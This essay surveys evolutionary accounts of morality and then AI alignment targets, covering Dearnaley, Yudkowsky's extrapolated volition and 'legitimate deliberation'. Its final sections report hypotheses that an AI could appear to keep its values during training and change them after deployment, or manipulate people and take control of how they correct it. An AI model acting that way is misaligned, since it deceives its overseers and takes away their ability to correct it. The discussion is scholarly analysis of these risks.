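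Sterelny and Fraser think moral truths are rules that belong to the best, or nearly the best, sets of norms for producing cooperation. The cooperation must bring large gains, and people must share them in a way that keeps it stable. "Do not be cruel" is probably such a rule. They compare everyday morality to ancient astronomy, which helped people navigate and keep track of the seasons although it was badly wrong about the heavens. People can discover moral truths by noticing how their actions make others feel, or by seeing how well neighbours with different norms do. Competition between groups also helps spread norms that support cooperation.

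One objection is that slaveholding societies cooperated too. Ancient Athens and Rome traded, built and fought wars on a large scale for centuries, and their rules required slaves to obey. If moral truths are about whatever makes a society work, those rules might seem to count as moral truths.

Before writing with Fraser, Sterelny made a broader form of this objection to Kitcher. He argued that early human cooperation grew out of sympathy, self-control, and trust between people who had faced predators and found food together. Explicit commands couldn't have started it, he thought, because they require language, which could develop only among people who already cooperated. He also argued that since farming began, norms have supported exploitation more than they have kept the peace, and have left most people worse off. Sterelny called this account a gross simplification, but thought it contained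 enough truth to leave Kitcher with a dilemma. Either the history of morality counts against Kitcher's defence, or the defence depends on what people might do with morality in the future.

Kitcher counts the abolition of slavery in the United States as progress, since impartial and well-informed people would prefer to live without slavery. This seems right, but the verdict depends mostly on what these imagined people would prefer, since they would reject a slave society even if it had little open conflict. This brings Kitcher's view close to contractualism, in which a norm needs the agreement of the people it affects.

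Sterelny and Fraser require norms to be fair enough to give almost everyone a reason to keep cooperating. They also expect many actual norms to be tools of exploitation that exist because of unequal power. They can therefore call the rules of slavery false, since slaves worked under threat rather than because the arrangement was fair to them. But slavery lasted for thousands of years, so cooperation can evidently be stable without being fair. If they reply that forced labour isn't cooperation, they have included fairness in the definition of cooperation without explaining why fairness matters. They also accept that a group may have to choose between larger gains and a fairer division of them, and facts about what makes cooperation work can't settle that choice alone.

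Copp's theory may seem especially vulnerable because it is a form of relativism. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, he replies that it still allows some acts to be wrong without qualification. Whether slavery is one of them probably depends on whether enslaved people count as members of the society. If they do, a code that lets other members own them hardly helps the members live together successfully. Slaveholders often denied that enslaved people were members, so the theory needs a way to show that this was a mistake.

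The essay *Morality and evolution 2* raises a different objection to Sterelny and Fraser. It accepts that cooperation benefits social animals such as humans but asks why this is a moral point. People can use facts about how to cooperate to get something they want, whereas they treat "murder is wrong" as binding in itself. Intelligent reptiles with hardly any social life might be worse off if they cooperated.

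Sterelny and Fraser accept much of this, since they describe moral thinking as a version of prudence. Most people benefit from fair cooperation most of the time, so humans evolved to care about moral rules without calculating the benefit of each choice. This explains why people feel bound by a norm even when breaking it would benefit them. It doesn't give someone who lacks that feeling and would gain from injustice any further reason to obey.

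### Arguments from evolution against moral beliefs

A debunking argument uses the origin of a value as a reason to doubt it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that someone once gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

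Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that humans evolved the capacity to make moral judgements because such judgements fostered cooperation. For example, a man who thinks stealing from a friend is shameful is better able to resist a temptation that could end the friendship. Joyce concludes that moral judgements are unjustified, since we can explain them without assuming that any of them are true. He therefore treats the link with cooperation as part of the case against morality, whereas Copp and Kitcher use it to defend morality.

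Sharon Street's argument, also from 2006, is a dilemma for moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and realists must explain how this influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be correct. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who recognized moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not they were right to value it.

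Street therefore rejects realism in favour of constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on people's own values and what follows from those values. Dale and Saad compare such facts to etiquette. Table manners evolved, but that doesn't make them mistaken, because people's attitudes determine what counts as good manners.

Both arguments are about natural selection, but similar ones apply to culture, and in some ways cultural values look more doubtful than genetic ones. A woman who had grown up elsewhere might have very different beliefs about marriage, but she would probably still fear pain and love her children. Parents and rulers can also teach norms for their own benefit, and a parasitic meme can spread without benefiting anyone who adopts it. These are good reasons for Wentworth to be wary of letting memes determine what people ought to do.

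In other ways, genetic values look more doubtful. Hayek estimates that human instincts developed over about 50,000 generations of life in small bands, but most people's ancestors have lived in a very different kind of society for only about 100 generations. He dismisses the demand for a just distribution of wealth as a leftover from the earlier period. People can also criticize a cultural norm and change it within a lifetime. If a family sees that its neighbours avoid feuds by settling quarrels in court, it can do the same.

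Sterelny and Fraser add that good norms often depend on the facts in a way that witch beliefs didn't. They argue that our norms about cruelty would probably be different if people could have cooperated only by supporting cruel punishments. Witch-hunters burned people although there were no witches, and the burnings didn't prevent crop failures or plague. If a community had persecuted people for having "tainted blood" instead of for dealing with the Devil, the practical results would have been much the same.

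This suggests testing a particular norm by asking whether people would still hold it if the facts that are supposed to justify it had been different. The test helps only if we know which facts matter. Sterelny and Fraser choose facts about cooperation because they think moral truths are about cooperation. A realist who thinks moral truths have nothing to do with cooperation can't use this answer, and faces Street's dilemma for both cultural and genetic values.

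Debunking arguments also threaten values that the people who use them may want to keep. The essay on purity rules gives similar histories for six values, including these four.

| What the original habit achieved | The feeling behind it | The value people came to hold for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding infection | Disgust at sleeping with someone who has had many partners | Sexual purity |
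| Deterring crime | Anger at being wronged | Wrongdoers should suffer even if it prevents no crime |
| Finding places with food | Contentment among plants | Preserving nature for its own sake |
| Gaining allies and status | Horror at others' suffering | Utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize overall welfare |

A utilitarian therefore can't reject purity just because it grew out of a useful habit. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not concern for everyone's welfare. The essay suggests that evolution could undermine both, since concern for distant strangers may be an extension of a habit that won people friends nearby. A better argument against purity rules is that they hurt people and that other methods now prevent disease more effectively. This argument relies on other values, as Hayek says any criticism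 of a norm must.

### Whether people can keep only the good parts

Wentworth thinks that if only some norms in a moral tradition are justified, people can keep those and drop the rest. The atheist in his imaginary debate wants the honesty that Christianity encouraged, but sees no need to say that the Israelites were right to kill every man, woman and child in Jericho. Wentworth says people can likewise keep the good parts of goodness without most of the rest, but can't really get rid of the bad parts without rejecting the whole.

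These claims are hard to combine. If the parts are so connected that people can't remove only the bad ones, the good ones may not last without them. Trinley Goldenberg, who doubted that people can pick out the good parts, pointed out that the dominant moral systems are products of selection. A replacement would have to outcompete them, and a set of norms chosen only for their goodness might not. Goldenberg thought the replacement would have to be a cohesive package.

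Chesterton had made a related objection to humanists who hoped to save the best of religion without the faith. He asked what would prevent one of them from wanting chastity without humility, and another from wanting humility without chastity. The American communes mentioned earlier give this worry some support, because those with demanding rituals tended to last longer. Members who abolished the rituals as pointless might then have found people less willing to share.

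Societies have often dropped one norm and kept the rest. Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet but went on arranging marriages. Many Christians campaigned against slavery, which the Bible tolerates, and remained Christians. These cases count against the idea that a tradition must be accepted or rejected as a whole, including Wentworth's claim that people have to reject all of it to get rid of the bad parts. The Christian abolitionists came closer to Hayek's advice, criticizing one practice by appealing to other beliefs in the same tradition.

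Both sides could cite Sweden, whose people are among the most trusting and least religious in the world. Wentworth's atheist can say that Swedes stayed honest after giving up their religion. The theist can answer that Swedes learned their honesty during centuries of Lutheranism, and that it is too early to tell whether it will last without the church.

Goldenberg's objection is about whether a reduced morality could spread, not whether it would be better. A woman can keep her promises and ignore purity rules today without outcompeting anyone. If she wants her grandchildren to keep their promises too, she needs a way to pass the norm on, such as stories, schools or ceremonies. Wentworth's dialogue leaves open how people would pass norms on once they had rejected goodness as a whole.

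## Whether AI should be aligned to culturally transmitted values

AI alignment researchers often describe their aim as making AI systems pursue "human values". To do this, an AI has to distinguish people's values from the other things they want or approve of. Suppose an AI manages a woman's money, and she gives her parents a third of her wages because she grew up believing that children should. If that belief is one of her values, the AI should make sure she can afford the payments. If it only reflects pressure from her family, perhaps the AI should help her stop.

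Dale and Saad divide alignment into a technical problem, how to make an AI act on a given set of values, and a normative problem, which values to choose. They think researchers have neglected the second. Many proposals assume that AI should do what humans prefer, but some human preferences are sadistic. Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral record, an AI that followed human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

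### The dispute over the phrase "human values"

The essay *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects that the phrase blurs the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good. It is also unclear whose values the phrase refers to. They could be the writer's, most people's, or those people would have after long reflection. Writers often seem to assume, without arguing for it, that everyone would come to value the same things with enough time and information. The essay recommends that writers state which preferences they mean, and say so if they think satisfying those preferences is morally good.

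A commenter, apparently Wentworth, replied that the vagueness of "values" is useful. Newcomers to alignment want to argue about whether AI should follow love or the Bible, although the main problem is how to give an AI any goal reliably. The commenter compares them to a committee planning a nuclear power plant that spends most of its time on the colour of the bike shed, because everyone has an opinion about that. A vague term lets newcomers each fill in their own answer and move on. The commenter also uses "values" as a placeholder for something in the human mind that nobody can yet define, and that "preferences", "goals" and "morality" don't capture.

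The critic replied that readers wouldn't know the vagueness was deliberate, and suggested "alignment target" instead. The commenter largely agreed when the subject is AI. Someone else thought "preferences" and "moral goodness" were about as ambiguous as "human values".

The vagueness probably does little harm in research on how to give an AI a goal, but it hides the disagreement about memetic values. Two researchers can agree that AI should follow human values but disagree about whether the woman's belief about her parents is one of them.

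### Values that people share through their genes

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. He would give this definition to future AIs that already want to follow human values and ask what the term means. It draws on evolutionary psychology, which explains how minds work by how they evolved. His examples include liking flowers, mild weather, beauty and honesty. Some of these adaptations serve a person and their relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that help people live together, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else.

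The definition covers only what the great majority of people share, and leaves open the questions on which they differ. In mathematical terms, people's shared moral intuitions give a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. A utility function *u*, which gives every outcome a score, is compatible with these intuitions if

*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) whenever the shared intuitions rank *x* above *y*.

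Suppose people everywhere prefer an honest society to a dishonest one but disagree about whether adults should obey their parents. These two features make four possible societies, which an AI could rank from best to worst in 24 ways. Only four of the rankings put both honest societies above both dishonest ones. In two of those four, the best society is one where adults obey their parents, and in the other two it is one where they don't. An AI that used any of the four would count as aligned.

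A norm that only some societies have would therefore usually get no protection, but the AI would have no reason to abolish it either. Dearnaley allows for one exception: if people who grow up in dangerous societies consistently care more about group cohesion, this tendency may be an adaptation too. The definition would then include a conditional rule, such as giving cohesion more weight for people with dangerous childhoods. Many norms might depend on such evolved tendencies to learn. Dearnaley notes that people aren't born afraid of snakes but easily learn from others which ones to fear. It is less clear whether his definition would count the learned norms or only the tendency to learn them.

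Dearnaley includes honesty in his list, but it may not belong there. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in most of the societies they studied. This could be because of shared genes or because nearly every society teaches children not to steal. Researchers would have to distinguish these explanations to know whether the definition covers returning a stranger's wallet. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible guesses, and he expects AIs to do most of the testing.

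One commenter objected that evolved values favour a person's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The Kenyan herders' raiding norms are an example of such favouritism. Dearnaley agreed that early humans favoured their own tribe, but replied that in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to define the tribe as the whole species and its pets. The commenter pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are fighting one another today. Dearnaley may be right, but his conclusion is based on consequences and doesn't follow from the intuitions people share.

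The same commenter thought that human values conflict too much to guide an AI, and that people split closer to 50–50 on questions where they can't all have their own way. Dearnaley answered that his definition excludes such questions. That keeps the definition consistent, but an AI that runs a school or a court still has to decide them.

Another exchange concerned a value that has changed over the centuries, as people have extended moral concern to more and more outsiders. Dearnaley accepts extending it to all humans but warns against extending it to badly aligned AI that is more capable than people, because such an AI could enslave or kill everyone. A commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters whatever evolutionary theory implies, and that people could keep such an AI in storage until they could treat it well. Dearnaley had no objection to storage if it was secure. Concern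 for all humans and concern for such an AI both go beyond what a band of hunter-gatherers needed, and Dearnaley chooses between them by how they affect human survival.

### What people would want if they knew more

Dearnaley doesn't want AI to follow every evolved preference. For example, people evolved to love sugar and fat, but they don't want diabetes. When an evolved preference now causes serious harm and there is no easy remedy, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

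He takes this idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of what Fred wants.

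Yudkowsky's proposal takes memetic values into account through its condition about growing up together. He wanted the AI to include the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", rather than work out what each person would become alone in a padded cell. He thought people's moral ideas had improved greatly over the past few thousand years. The AI could still leave out some cultural influences, such as trashy television. Whether a value counts depends on whether people would keep it after learning and talking more, not on whether they learned it from others.

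The condition matters for norms such as foot-binding, which no family could safely abandon alone. A mother who learned more might still have bound her daughter's feet, but if all the families had learned and talked together, they might have agreed to stop.

But the result could depend on whom people talk to, as with the man in Byrnes's example whose friends admire either walkers or readers. An AI that predicts his later values has to choose which friends to imagine him having. Yudkowsky answers that the prediction should proceed as people would wish, but he accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different results. He wanted the AI to leave options open where it couldn't predict people's wishes, and to shut down safely if those wishes were too chaotic to work out.

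Yudkowsky added a note saying that the text had become obsolete within two days but was still not far off. He had realized that he was confusing the question of how an AI should find out what people want with the question of what kind of world would be pleasant to live in. He meant the proposal only as a starting point that people's wishes could then replace.

One of Dearnaley's readers thought his proposal was more a continuation of Yudkowsky's than an alternative to it. Dearnaley largely agreed. He regards the willingness to reflect and change as an evolved human value. But he thinks Yudkowsky's definition is too loose to start research from, and he doubts that anyone can know whether the process would reach a single answer.

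### Good reasoning as the target

*Legitimate Deliberation* proposes that AI should aim at good reasoning instead of directly at human values. It starts with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about rain if learning that he puts the chance at 80% would lead her to put it at 80% too. People can endorse the wrong things, so the essay uses "legitimacy" for what they ought to endorse. Legitimate reasoning, for example, is logically valid and has not been manipulated to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

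The distinction matters when people correct an AI. If the AI trusts every correction it will ever receive, it may manipulate people into approving of what it does. The essay proposes that the AI discount any belief it could reach only by manipulating people or by taking control of how they correct it. This would also protect it from "mind-viruses", ideas that take hold without good reasons.

A memetic value would then depend on how people came to hold it and how well they could defend it. This resembles Christman's history test, but it applies a general standard of reasoning that doesn't depend on what each person would disown. The essay's signs of legitimacy also include fair trials, democratic decisions and a chance for the people concerned to object. People learn these norms from one another, so the AI would need some memetic values to judge the rest.

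One commenter objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict just as their values do, and could lead an AI to different conclusions. For instance, one village may accept whatever its elders decide after discussion, while another insists on a vote. The essay expresses hope that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would keep improving it with human help, but warns that an AI that avoided most but not all kinds of manipulation could still cause a catastrophe.

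None of the three proposals discusses the norms in the table, but they seem to imply these results.

| Norm | Dearnaley | Yudkowsky | *Legitimate Deliberation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a stranger's wallet | Counts if the feeling behind it is a shared adaptation | Probably counts, since better-informed people would still want their own wallets back | Counts if the reasons for it survive open criticism |
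| Giving parents a third of one's wages | Left open | Counts if the children would still want to after learning more | Counts if nobody manipulated them into it and the reasons are good |
| Hunting witches | The wish to be safe counts, but the hunts don't | Doesn't count, since people would know there were no witches | Doesn't count, since the courts relied on torture |

### Whether an AI would keep the values it learned

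Dale and Saad argue that all such proposals have to deal with debunking arguments like Joyce's and Street's. The arguments matter even if they are unsound, because an AI might change its values after reading them. They could also affect the choice of what to align AI to, since people might want to give up a preference when they learn how it evolved. If evolution favoured certain beliefs about fairness because they helped people cooperate, that might bear on which ways of combining people's preferences are fair.

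This last point raises a problem for Dearnaley, who relies on the evolved sense of fairness to conclude that every human's interests count. He can avoid the debunking argument, since he claims only that humans have this sense, not that it is morally correct. But then he hasn't explained why an AI ought to follow it. Dearnaley says he is giving practical advice to people who don't want humanity to die out, though one commenter accused him of hiding a moral claim.

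Dale and Saad see no safe way to train an AI to handle debunking arguments. Withholding the arguments would probably fail, because the ideas behind them are scattered throughout its training data. If it accepted every such argument, it would soon lose the values its designers intended. If it learned to accept only good ones, such as arguments against favouring one's own group, it might go too far and also give up the belief that friends and family matter.

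An AI might also apply this reasoning to its own training. It would know that humans chose its first values, and that they often shape others' values for reasons that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare it to a child with a strict religious upbringing who hides her doubts until she is somewhere she can explore them. An AI could similarly appear to keep its values during training and change them after deployment. It would be inferring, as many people do about their own upbringing, that values it learned from others are not really its own.

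Dale and Saad think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agree. Suppose a parliament of three must be unanimous, and a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each member. The argument would persuade all three one time in 1,000 if they judge independently, but one time in ten if they all reason alike. The plan also works only if doing nothing is safe for a while, which Dale and Saad accept is not true in combat or on a highway.
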